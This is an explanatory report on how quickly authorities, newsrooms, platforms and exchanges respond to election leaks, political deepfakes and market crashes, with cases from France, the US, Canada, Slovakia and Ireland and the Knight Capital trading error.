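French security officials warned the political parties about hacking and disinformation in late summer 2016. In October the cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held a workshop for parties with seats in the French or European parliament, and all attended except the National Front. ANSSI visited Macron's headquarters in February 2017, and his staff then moved from the messaging app Telegram to WhatsApp.

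Since December, the campaign had been receiving phishing emails, which imitate trusted senders to obtain passwords. Mounir Mahjoubi, its digital director, sent the team screenshots of the fake addresses every week. The attackers still got into the accounts of at least five people close to Macron, and the latest stolen email dates from 24 April, eleven days before the leak. But the staff had assumed from the start that somebody might publish their email, so they used it for routine business, kept confidential matters to encrypted apps and discussed anything sensitive in person. The campaign had also made the hacking attempts public, so reporters already knew the background when the files appeared.

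Mahjoubi said the campaign had also fed the attackers false logins and documents to make them waste time checking. One leaked email describes a plan to scrap Airbus military aircraft and buy from Boeing. It is addressed to characters invented by two French comedians, with a copy to a CIA agent from a spy comedy. It is unclear how many such documents the campaign planted. IBTimes UK's *Did Emmanuel Macron outsmart Russian hackers by planting fake information?* quotes the view that Mahjoubi's early description fits false login details better than false documents. If the decoys worked, they lengthened the verification delay for everyone, including honest reporters.

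France also had an election commission that newsrooms would listen to. Its five members come from the country's highest administrative, civil and audit courts. Didier-Roland Tabuteau, who chaired it in 2022, told a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête concernant l’organisation des élections en France* (2025) that it must approve candidates' official posters and leaflets, but otherwise has only moral authority and cannot punish anyone. It can refer a case to prosecutors, which it last did in 2017. The commission exists only around presidential elections and takes a few hours or days to set up. Isabelle de Silva, its chief rapporteur in 2022, told the same hearing that it has a process for checking reports hour by hour on voting weekends.

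Editors probably found it easier to accept a request from judges than one from the government, in which Macron had been economy minister. Most traditional media agreed to wait until after the vote. The newspaper *Le Monde* told readers it would publish any revelations once it had investigated them.

### Late release, dull emails and the silence rule

Macron won with 66.1% of the vote, but the result is weak evidence that the response worked. He had consistently polled 20 to 25 points ahead of Le Pen, and Jeangène Vilmer thinks he would probably have won even if the response had been worse. It is more useful to ask whether the leak reached French voters and whether they had reason to care about it.

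The attackers were poor at reaching French voters. The Belgian researcher Nicolas Vanderbiest found that 76% of the 1,654 accounts most involved in spreading the leak were not French. The hashtag was in English, and some of the forged emails were too crude to believe.

The timing both helped and hurt the attackers. France's election silence lasted 44 hours, until the last polls closed at 20:00 on Sunday. During it, candidates could not make public statements or give interviews, and nobody could lawfully distribute election propaganda electronically. French law also forbids candidates to raise a new controversy too late for opponents to answer it. These rules do not restrain an anonymous user of a foreign message board. If Macron's staff had needed five more minutes, they could not have lawfully answered the leak before the vote. However, the silence also gave broadcasters a reason not to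 cover the story, and the attackers had almost no time to get it into the mainstream press. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, also thought the leak had come too late to affect the election.

The emails were also dull. *The Macron leak that wasn't*, published by the European think tank ECFR, describes them under the heading "Gigabytes of Nothingness". The campaign deserves some credit for keeping sensitive matters out of email, but Macron's short political career also left less to find.

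Procedure explains why the response was fast and, in large part, why the press held back. Voters lost little from this restraint, but that was largely luck. If the files had contained proof of a serious crime, the judges' request would still have kept it out of the main news media until people had voted.

### Why thousands of files are harder to check than one

Macron had faced a simpler fake two days before the leak. At 19:00 on 3 May, a 4chan user posted two documents suggesting that he had a company and a secret bank account in the Caribbean. Le Pen alluded to the rumour on live television just before 23:00. Researchers and journalists showed within about two days that the documents were forgeries. Some of those journalists belonged to CrossCheck, a project in which 37 French newsrooms shared fact-checking during the campaign.

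The leak came to about 15 gigabytes and took months to check. On 31 July, 87 days after the leak, WikiLeaks published 21,075 of the emails, which it described as verified. One journalist who investigated the files for a year estimated that about 80% of the material was genuine. Ten people reading one email a minute without a break would have needed 35 hours to read those 21,075 emails, and polling stations opened about 36 hours after the leak.

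Checking a random sample of the emails could easily miss a few altered ones. If someone had altered 20 of the 21,075 emails, a random sample of 100 would contain none of those 20 about 91% of the time. Many mail servers attach a cryptographic signature to each email, and the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the signed text. A valid signature is good evidence that the email it is attached to is unaltered, but not that other emails are. Spreadsheets and photographs normally have no such signature.

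A newspaper can narrow the task by verifying only what it wants to publish. It makes sense to start with the most damaging documents, since a forger has the most reason to tamper with those. But a genuine document can still mislead. One folder in the leak had a name that suggested recent files on Macron, but it held papers from 2002, when he was a student, about a SIM card manufacturer and a businessman he had nothing to do with. A tweet that used the folder to ask whether Macron was arming the Islamic State group received almost 2,000 retweets. Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* argues that the mixture of real and forged material exploited the media's limited ability to verify it quickly.

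Mixing fake documents with real ones can also help the target. One of Macron's colleagues later admitted that the obvious fakes had let the team pass off real emails as forgeries, including one in which a manager planned to lay off as many employees as possible after 5 May. Voters may reasonably want to know such things. Reporters later used the files to explain how Macron had raised almost €13 million without an established party or public money, and they found nothing illegal. A platform that holds back a leak may therefore keep thousands of real documents from the public, a risk that does not arise with a fabricated recording.

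### The New York Post's laptop story

In the United States three years later, social media companies imposed a hold themselves. On 14 October 2020, 20 days before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden had reportedly left at a repair shop in Delaware. His father, Joe Biden, was the Democratic candidate. Rudy Giuliani, a lawyer for Donald Trump, had given the newspaper a copy of the hard drive. Hunter Biden had sat on the board of Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company. In the main email, an adviser to the company thanked him for the chance to meet his father.

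The companies had reason to be suspicious. Russian intelligence had leaked stolen Democratic emails in 2016, and the account of the repair shop sounded odd. Facebook announced the same day that it was reducing the story's distribution until outside fact-checkers could check whether it was false. Twitter stopped users from posting links to it, citing its rules on hacked material and private information, and locked the newspaper's account. Because Twitter's block depended mainly on how someone had obtained the material, proof that the emails were real would not have been enough to lift it.

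Twitter changed its policy late on 15 October and allowed the links the next day. But it initially refused to apply the new policy to old tweets, so the newspaper's account stayed locked until 30 October, for 16 of the last 20 days before the election. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later recalled that the company's hold had lasted five or seven days.

These holds were too long to count as fully reversible. At a half-life of about six hours, a post gets more than 99% of its reposts within two days, so a two-day block limits its spread nearly as much as permanent removal. People could still read the article on the newspaper's website or hear about it on television, but lifting the block could not restore the sharing the story lost on Twitter during its first two days.

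The FBI and the *New York Post* could have shortened the check. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019 but did not publicly confirm that it was genuine. The *Post* had published images of the emails without the original files, which carry the signatures. The security researcher Robert Graham authenticated the main email after he received it in its original form in late October. By then, 51 former intelligence officials had written that the story looked like a Russian operation, while acknowledging that they had no evidence of Russian involvement.

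In March 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that two experts had authenticated nearly 22,000 emails on a copy of the drive. They could not authenticate most of its 217 gigabytes, partly because other people had handled the drive carelessly. Prosecutors used material from the laptop at Hunter Biden's 2024 trial, and no evidence has emerged that Russia was behind the leak. Although the email is authentic, it does not prove what the *New York Post* inferred from it, since a message of thanks cannot show what anyone discussed at a meeting, or even that a formal meeting took place.

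Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, said on the day of the block that stopping links without explanation was unacceptable. In 2021 he told Congress that the block had been a "total mistake". Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in 2024 that Facebook should not have reduced the story's distribution, and that it no longer demotes stories in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers. One badly judged hold led Facebook to give up a tool that might have been useful against fakes.

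A nearby election raises both the harm from leaving a false story up and the harm from suppressing a true one, because neither mistake can be put right after the vote. It therefore does not automatically lower the probability at which acting before verification makes sense. The French request to the media had the advantage of lasting less than two days and leaving the files online. American law would not allow a French-style silence for the press. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to publish an editorial on election day urging people to vote a particular way.

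### Canada's panel

In 2019, Canada adopted the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, which set out in advance who would decide whether to warn the public about interference in an election. The decision belonged to five senior civil servants: the head of the civil service, the prime minister's national security adviser and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. Karina Gould, the minister responsible, said that year that the plan followed the French response to the Macron leaks.

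The panel could announce a threat only if it endangered Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. The Government of Canada's *Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* states that one incident or an accumulation of them could meet this threshold. All five members had to agree, so the default was to stay silent. "If there is no agreement, there is no announcement," an official told reporters at a 2019 briefing covered by HuffPost Canada. An official quoted in CFJC Today's *Federal announcement about a threat to coming election* said that a panel that stepped in 20 or 30 times would itself disrupt the election.

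The panel made no announcement in the 2019 or 2021 elections, the Canadian broadcaster CJME reported, and it made none in 2025. Perhaps nothing serious enough happened, but critics suspect that the threshold is too high. The hardest case for the panel is that of Kenny Chiu, a Conservative who lost his seat near Vancouver in 2021 after false stories about him spread in Chinese-language media. Officials could not establish whether the Chinese state was directing the stories. Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led the public inquiry into foreign interference, concluded in 2024 that there was a reasonable possibility the stories had affected the result in his district. She also found that interference had not changed which party won nationally.

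Morris Rosenberg, a former senior official, had already recommended in his independent review of the 2021 election that the government study whether to tell the public about incidents below the threshold. By the 2025 election, officials were holding weekly briefings, where they disclosed an information campaign on the Chinese app WeChat about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, and an online campaign against Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate. In testimony published by the Government of Canada, Nathalie Drouin, a member of the panel, later assured a parliamentary committee that the election had been secure.

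In March 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced a replacement for the protocol, called the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections, which responds to four of the inquiry's recommendations. The panel now coordinates the government's whole response during a campaign and is meant to have a sixth member from outside government, chosen in consultation with the political parties. If no one is found, the panel carries on without a sixth member. Within a week of the start of each campaign, the government must issue a statement explaining what it can do about threats and how it may communicate. After the election, the panel must publish a report on its decisions.

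The threshold for an announcement is still high. Under the Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*, the panel considers how badly an incident undermines the election, how far it could damage trust in the result and how confident officials are in their information. These correspond to the harm and the probability in the rule for acting before verification. The government's *Keeping Canada’s Election Free and Fair* separately describes the damage a mistaken warning could do: an announcement might alarm people needlessly, influence the vote or help the attackers. *Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the basic idea has not changed since 2019.

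The panel still has to decide by consensus, and the directive sets no time limit for its decisions. Before any announcement, the panel must also inform the prime minister, the other party leaders and the election authority. Nobody has measured how long this would take, because the panel has never made an announcement. Macron's campaign had four hours between the first links to the leaked documents and the start of the legal ban on campaigning. In a similar emergency, Canadian officials could contact a platform or warn a candidate without waiting for the panel to agree on an announcement.

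## Deepfakes in the last days of an election campaign

A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Checking a deepfake means examining one file, compared with thousands of emails in the case of Macron's campaign, and a reporter can often phone the people it depicts. The check can still take most of a day, which may be too long just before a vote. View counts show how widely a fake spread, but not how many viewers believed it or changed their vote.

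### Slovakia, September 2023

On Thursday 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a video lasting two minutes and 13 seconds began to circulate. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. Imitations of their voices discussed buying votes from the Roma minority. The International Press Institute (IPI) reconstructed the day's events. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) gives the time when AFP began its check.

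| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video, according to data stored with the file |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posts it on the messaging service Telegram |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| about 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link |
| 15:45 | AFP, a news agency that checks facts for Facebook's owner, Meta, starts work on it |
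| 15:58 | *Denník N* posts that the video is a hoax |
| 16:41 | The police warn of manipulated recordings about the election |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its fact-check |

The first three hours were detection delay. Harabin's Telegram post reached about 13,000 people in all, but nobody in a position to respond seems to have noticed the video until it was on Facebook. *Denník N* then answered within 40 minutes of Tódová receiving the link, because she knew she had never had the conversation. AFP took six hours because it had to convince strangers, so its fact-checker, Robert Barca, consulted experts and listed the passages where the intonation sounded unnatural. If sharing on Facebook has the six-hour half-life measured on X, about a tenth of the shares of Marček's post had happened by the time the newspaper answered, and more than half by the time AFP did.

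Marček's posts received about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. Barca put the total at over 100,000 views. Facebook labelled the video as false that day, but Marček's post was still up in November. Other platforms blocked or deleted copies after Slovak officials alerted them, but Telegram did not. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told IPI that the damage takes a few hours and the reaction takes days. His description fits the removals but not the first public answer, which came much sooner even though the country was in its pre-election silence.

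### Whether the clip affected the result

Robert Fico's party, Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9% of the vote. Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with just under 18%. Exit polls had put it ahead, and some commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung the election.

The exit polls are poor evidence that the clip changed votes, because they ask people how they just voted, and any change should already show up in the answers. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. They also point to conditions that long predated the clip: only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, many felt close to Russia, and over half already believed stories about election manipulation.

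The clip's known reach also looks too small to have created a five-point gap. Even if each of its 100,000 views came from a different person, those viewers would be about 3% of Slovakia's 3.5 million Facebook users, and most of them would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Tomáš Valášek, the losing party's vice-president, also doubted that the clip had worked, although he had every reason to blame it. In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, he said his party's analysis suggested it had done better than Smer among undecided voters in the last days of the campaign.

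*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, however, argues that the audio played a key role by bringing disenchanted voters to the polls. This could have happened without anyone switching parties, and the audio may have reached more people than view counts show, because they leave out emails and private messages. But the paper describes its analysis as speculative. A large effect seems unlikely, though nobody has the data to rule out a small one.

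### Ireland, October 2025

Late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook. An imitation of a newsreader from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, announced that the independent candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. An AI-generated Connolly then confirmed it, and a fake correspondent said that Friday's vote had been cancelled.

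Art O'Leary, the head of the electoral commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his staff spotted the video at 22:30, within minutes of its appearance, and contacted Meta before midnight. He said Meta had suspended the account by the time people got up (Irish Examiner, *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*). The Irish Times (2025) reported that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours, which would put its removal at around 10:00, and that Meta acted after a query from the *Irish Independent*. On either account, the commission took at most an hour and a half to contact Meta, and Meta took most of the night to act. If the *Irish Independent*'s query prompted the removal, the commission's direct line to Meta achieved less than O'Leary believed.

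The commission's quick detection also covered only that one video. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reported that a YouTube channel carrying the same group's videos was still active on Wednesday morning, and that some of the videos had been there for over a month. YouTube then closed the channel. A September check of accounts using RTÉ's name might have kept the October video off the channel.

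The withdrawal video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook. The Irish Post reported nearly 200,000 views for the fake account's videos. Connolly condemned the video as a fabrication. The claim that she had withdrawn was unusually easy to disprove, because she was visibly still campaigning and voters had two more days to notice. She had led her nearest rival by 38% to 20% in a poll the week before, and she won. Nothing suggests that the video lost her many votes.

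### Texas, October 2026

The fake aimed at James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was harder to disprove. A man calling himself Zyon Lewis said in the video that Talarico, a former teacher, had sexually abused him when Lewis was a pupil in 2012. The video appeared on X on Tuesday 20 October 2026, two weeks before election day. Early voting had opened the day before, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

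Somebody created the X account in September using the name and photograph of a real man, Lewis, according to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026). Fifteen bots shared the video at once, an account with 185,000 followers picked it up, and by Wednesday it had over 500,000 views. That day Lewis denied being the man in the video, and Lead Stories published his denial in *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Also on Wednesday, the research company Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had run the same kind of story against the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in 2024.

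X removed the first posts and suspended the users. But copies were still online a week after the video appeared, some with hundreds of shares, according to the Associated Press report *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026).

The view count includes people outside Texas, automated accounts and repeat viewings. No published evidence shows how the video affected votes. Even a one-day delay mattered, however, because early voting was under way and anyone who voted on Tuesday or Wednesday after seeing the video could not change their vote.

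| From the first known public post | Slovakia | Ireland | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left until election day | 2 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| First denial | 4 hours | by the next day | by the next day |
| First published check | 10 hours | by the next day | by the next day |
| Removal of the main post | labelled, still up in November | 12 hours or less | within a week |
| Reported views | over 100,000 across platforms | almost 30,000 for one Facebook video | over 500,000 by the next day |

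### Reconstructing a start time

Measuring any of these delays requires knowing when a fake first appeared, and removing the fake often destroys the evidence. *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025) examines one such case, a fabricated recording from April 2024 in which the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., seemed to direct the armed forces to act against China. The original YouTube video and its channel later disappeared, and a web archive had no copy of the page.

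Zagrusvon, a master's student at Auckland University of Technology, instead combined press and official reports with surviving online traces and another company's statistics on the channel's activity. These sources gave a window in which the recording could first have become public. The dissertation converts all times to one time zone and measures the delay from that window to each responder's first visible action. Because the starting point is a range of times, each responder has a minimum and a maximum delay.

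The president's communications office was the first authority to respond, at 20:31 on 23 April, three to four days after the estimated upload around 19 or 20 April. Major news organisations repeated the warning within hours. The responses of platforms, cybersecurity agencies and politicians became public later, through reports of investigations and account removals.

This order describes only what outsiders could see. Zagrusvon found no public warning labels on the recording, but YouTube's systems might have flagged it internally. The method also can't separate the time taken to detect the recording from the time taken to verify it. The president's office might have spent three days checking the recording, or it might have heard of it that afternoon and answered at once. Platforms could preserve this evidence by keeping a fake's upload time, view history and internal alerts when they delete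 it.

### Why a check takes hours

Finding the original can quickly settle whether an image or clip is fake. Two days after the 2026 midterms, Full Fact's *Fake images of Donald Trump being carried after US midterm elections* (2026) traced a picture of the president supposedly fainting over the results to an AI video shared months earlier. In Slovakia, the clip could be traced only as far as a hidden Telegram account, from which Harabin had forwarded it. Telegram had no way to search inside videos, and the tool that researchers used for Facebook did not cover personal profiles, where most of the sharing took place.

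Politicians shown in a video are easier to reach than private citizens because they have press officers. The Russian-linked videos of 2026 used private citizens. One imitated a Cleveland television report and claimed that former staff had accused Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, of sexual assault. It showed Haya Akbik, a former intern, who told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were invented.

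Software that detects AI-made media is only a partial answer. Barca knew of no affordable and reliable tool for audio in 2023, but by 2026 fact-checkers routinely used one. Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026) describes a fake report, supposedly from the Maine station WABI, that the Senate candidate Troy Jackson had threatened to cut his staff in half with an axe. The detection service Hive Moderation rated the audio as 99.1% likely to be AI-generated. But a synthetic voice can also read out a true report, so the rating did not prove the story false. The station manager's statement that WABI had never made or broadcast the video was stronger evidence. Lead Stories also looked for matching reports from other news organisations and found none.

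General-purpose chatbots are worse at detecting fakes. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Its researcher Ahmed (2026) describes the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Six chatbots all refused to endorse false written claims about elections, although they made some factual errors. The researchers then used AI tools to make fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and an official-looking memo about ineligible voters. When they asked chatbots whether these were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. The chatbots failed again in a later test, after a California law began requiring AI companies to attach origin data to generated images and offer free detection tools.

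These results concern fakes that chatbots accepted as real. Ahmed does not report how often the chatbots called real pictures fake, and a newsroom would need both error rates before relying on an answer. A voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious picture may become more confident that it is genuine.

### What can shorten it

A denial from the person shown is usually the fastest evidence, but its value depends on what the fake claims. WABI can check its own broadcasts, and anyone could see that Connolly was still a candidate. Šimečka's denial about a private conversation was weaker evidence, because a guilty politician would have denied it too. Lewis's denial was useful because it came from the supposed accuser, who had no obvious reason to protect Talarico.

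Direct reporting channels save time only if platforms act on the reports. During the Irish election, researchers at EDMO Ireland, which monitors disinformation, could report posts through a channel set up by the signatories of a European code of conduct on disinformation. The signatories include several platforms, but X did not take part. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, found that TikTok took 6 hours on average to respond, Meta 8 and LinkedIn about 20.

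The platforms acted on about half of the 177 reported items. They removed all 49 illegal items or blocked them in Ireland. Most of these were photographs of ballots. They acted on 13 of 26 AI-generated items and only 13 of 85 other items of election disinformation. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn took no action on the AI items EDMO Ireland reported, though Meta removed the Connolly video that the electoral commission had reported. Having a clear rule seems to have mattered more than having a fast way to report items. Platform staff could recognise a photographed ballot at a glance, but they often could not explain why one false claim broke their rules and a similar one did not.

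Newsrooms can also avoid repeating each other's work. Before the midterms, Lead Stories joined the Associated Press and five other newsrooms in tracking election misinformation. Once one of them has called WABI, the others don't need to. Earlier cases also help. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, linked the Talarico and Brown videos to Storm-1516 partly because the accounts sharing them had shared the network's older material. Such a link could justify a temporary hold on a new video while someone looks for the person in it.

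Origin records are data that a camera or an AI program attaches to a picture or recording about when and how it was made, ideally with a cryptographic signature. In Slovakia, unsigned data preserved by Telegram showed that someone had created the video two hours before Harabin posted it, but not who. The records are easy to lose, since a screenshot or a re-recording does not carry them over. O'Brien and Culloty note a similar weakness in YouTube's labels for synthetic media, which are lost when someone downloads the video. A missing record therefore proves little, but a valid signature from a camera can help show within seconds that a recording is genuine.

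### Response teams in the 2026 midterms

On election day, Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that the leading AI companies had set up their own election teams, reviving a practice familiar from social media. An AI company can check whether its own system produced a fake and close the account responsible, but it cannot delete the fake from X or Facebook. It can also act before anything spreads. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. By then, legitimate outlets had published some of the stories. ChatGPT also began answering requests for election-fraud pictures with cartoons, which no one has to verify.

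There are no public figures on how quickly these teams detected a fake, traced it or warned a platform. There is better evidence for the newsrooms because their fact-checks are dated. Lead Stories published its check of the Talarico video one day after the video appeared. Its other checks often don't show when the fake first went online, so an average cannot be calculated from them. The US government's cybersecurity agency, which had publicly identified Russian videos in past elections, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the new ones.

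### True recordings dismissed as fakes

Fakes also give people a way to deny real recordings, which the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit. Thousands of people had attended the rally and reporters had filmed it, so the claim was easy to refute. PolitiFact found that other politicians also blamed AI that year, and that much of the misleading viral material was real footage edited without AI.

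A voice recording with no other witnesses is harder to verify. In a clip that spread during the 2026 campaign, a voice identified as that of Moss, a congressional candidate in Michigan, says the purpose of his campaign is to secure American support for Israel. Moss called the clip a fabrication, according to NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’*. The group that had posted it on Reddit in November 2025 did not immediately respond to questions. His denial may well be true, but it is not enough to establish that the clip is fake.

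Detectors can label a genuine recording as fake, just as a dishonest politician can. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If one in 20 of the recordings it examines is fake, half of those it flags will be genuine. A platform that removed every flagged clip, or every clip that a candidate denied, could keep a genuine recording from voters until after the election. Labelling the clip as disputed would do less damage if it turned out to be genuine, and the platform could still remove it once someone like the WABI manager or the real Zyon Lewis had confirmed by telephone that it was fake.

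## Trading halts and false news reports in stock markets

A stock exchange can stop trading without first checking whether the news behind a price fall is true. It uses a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading automatically when prices move past a set limit, so it only has to know the price. US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 and rewrote the rules after a much shorter crash in May 2010.

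### The crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. It spread to shares within minutes.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A fund company's program starts selling E-mini contracts |
| 14:42 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies is 3.9% below the previous day's close |
| 14:45:28 | An automatic rule pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
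| 14:47 | The Dow reaches its low, 9.16% down |
| 14:51 | The fund company's program stops selling |
| 15:00 | The Dow is 4.26% down |
| 16:00 | The Dow closes 3.20% down |

On May 6, 2010, the Dow lost 573 points in the five minutes before its low and regained 543 in the next minute and a half. These figures come from *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010). Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, at the time.

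FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC. The fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Volume was rising partly because fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster as the market got worse. By 14:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term sellers as a group had sold about 80,000, and long-term buyers had bought only about 50,000.

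Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. In a fast fall, each sale can trigger the next. CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, had software that paused trading when such a chain was about to push the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade, according to IFM (2011), a training institute for the futures industry. The E-mini was at its lowest price of the day when the pause began, and it started to recover afterwards.

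A five-second pause interrupted the fall, and nobody at CME had to know its cause. Five days later, Schapiro told Congress that the SEC could not point to a single cause. Its staff had found no mistyped order and no sign of hackers, but they had more than 17 million trades from one hour to examine. The official report, which traced the crash to the fund company's program, came out on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. People were still revising the explanation five years later. In April 2015, according to the AI Incident Database, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with manipulating the market, partly through E-mini orders that he had placed just before the crash and planned to cancel.

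The fund company's program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, while prices rose. If the pause helped, it did so without removing the suspected cause. The timing is good evidence that it helped, and an official advisory committee concluded that it had, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. But this was one episode, and buyers might have returned anyway once prices were so low. The committee also warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

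No pause applied to individual shares across all exchanges, and some fell much further than the index. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares so that its staff could look for buyers, while other exchanges kept trading at normal speed. Schapiro reported a disagreement over whether this had attracted buyers or had only sent sellers to exchanges that had no buyers. Some sell orders had no minimum price, and once the real buyers had gone, these orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as one cent that dealers never expected anyone to accept. One share opened and closed above $40 but traded for a penny in between.

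The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required a 10% fall in the Dow. Under the rules at the time, even a fall that large would not have halted trading after 14:30.

After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 14:40 and 15:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 14:40. Schapiro's early count was that this affected 286 securities, and the final count was more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The 60% cutoff was arbitrary. If a $40 share had been sold for $15, the sale was cancelled, but a sale at $17 stood and the seller lost $23.

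### The rules since then

The first circuit breakers for single shares followed in June 2010. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that when a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. The rule took effect only after a trade at an extreme price, and a mistaken trade could set it off. The first halt was in shares of the Washington Post Company, whose price had appeared to double because of trades that the exchange later cancelled.

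Today's rules, known as Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), prevent the extreme trade itself. The LULD Plan forbids trades too far above or below a share's reference price, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. The permitted distance is 5% for most large companies and 10% for most others. It is wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for many shares it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

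If a large company's shares have been trading at an average of $25, nobody may trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest price that any seller is asking drops to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state", and traders have 15 seconds to buy everything on offer at that price or withdraw the offers. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share must declare a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. The pause also applies to every other exchange and to private trading away from the exchanges, according to *Guardrails for Market Volatility* by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body.

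The 15-second period is a first check that disrupts trading little. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states in 2025, of which only 11.1% were followed by a pause. There were 10,763 pauses, or 43 on an average trading day. About 65% were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of all securities. The committee's figures imply about one pause a year for the average security. If each pause lasted five minutes, the pauses took up about 1/20,000 of all trading time. Many of them probably interrupted fully justified price changes, but false positives are easy to tolerate when each one stops trading for only five minutes.

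A separate set of limits covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither rule applies from 15:25 onwards, but a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

Exchanges can still cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. An SEC order of September 2010 replaced the improvised 60% threshold with thresholds published in advance. These range from 3% for high-priced shares to 10% for low-priced ones when the mistake is isolated and occurs in regular hours, and the threshold is 30% when an event affects 20 or more securities. Since 2022, exchanges have mostly stopped reviewing trades made while the price bands were working, because the bands should already have blocked any absurd price. A seller who panics and sells at 4% below the reference price therefore cannot have the trade cancelled.

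### Knight Capital and the missing off switch

These rules take effect when prices move far enough. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the largest US share dealers, did most of its damage without moving prices that far.

Knight Capital had updated the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and that nobody checked. An old function on that server started running again. It was supposed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when the order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the rest, so the server kept buying and selling. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* found that 212 small customer orders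 led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy. If the loss had built up evenly, at about $10 million a minute, stopping the program after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

From about 08:00, an hour and a half before trading opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers tried to repair the fault while the system was still running. They wrongly suspected the new code and removed it from the servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function there too and made the losses grow faster. Disconnecting the program would not have required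 them to diagnose the fault first, as the repair did.

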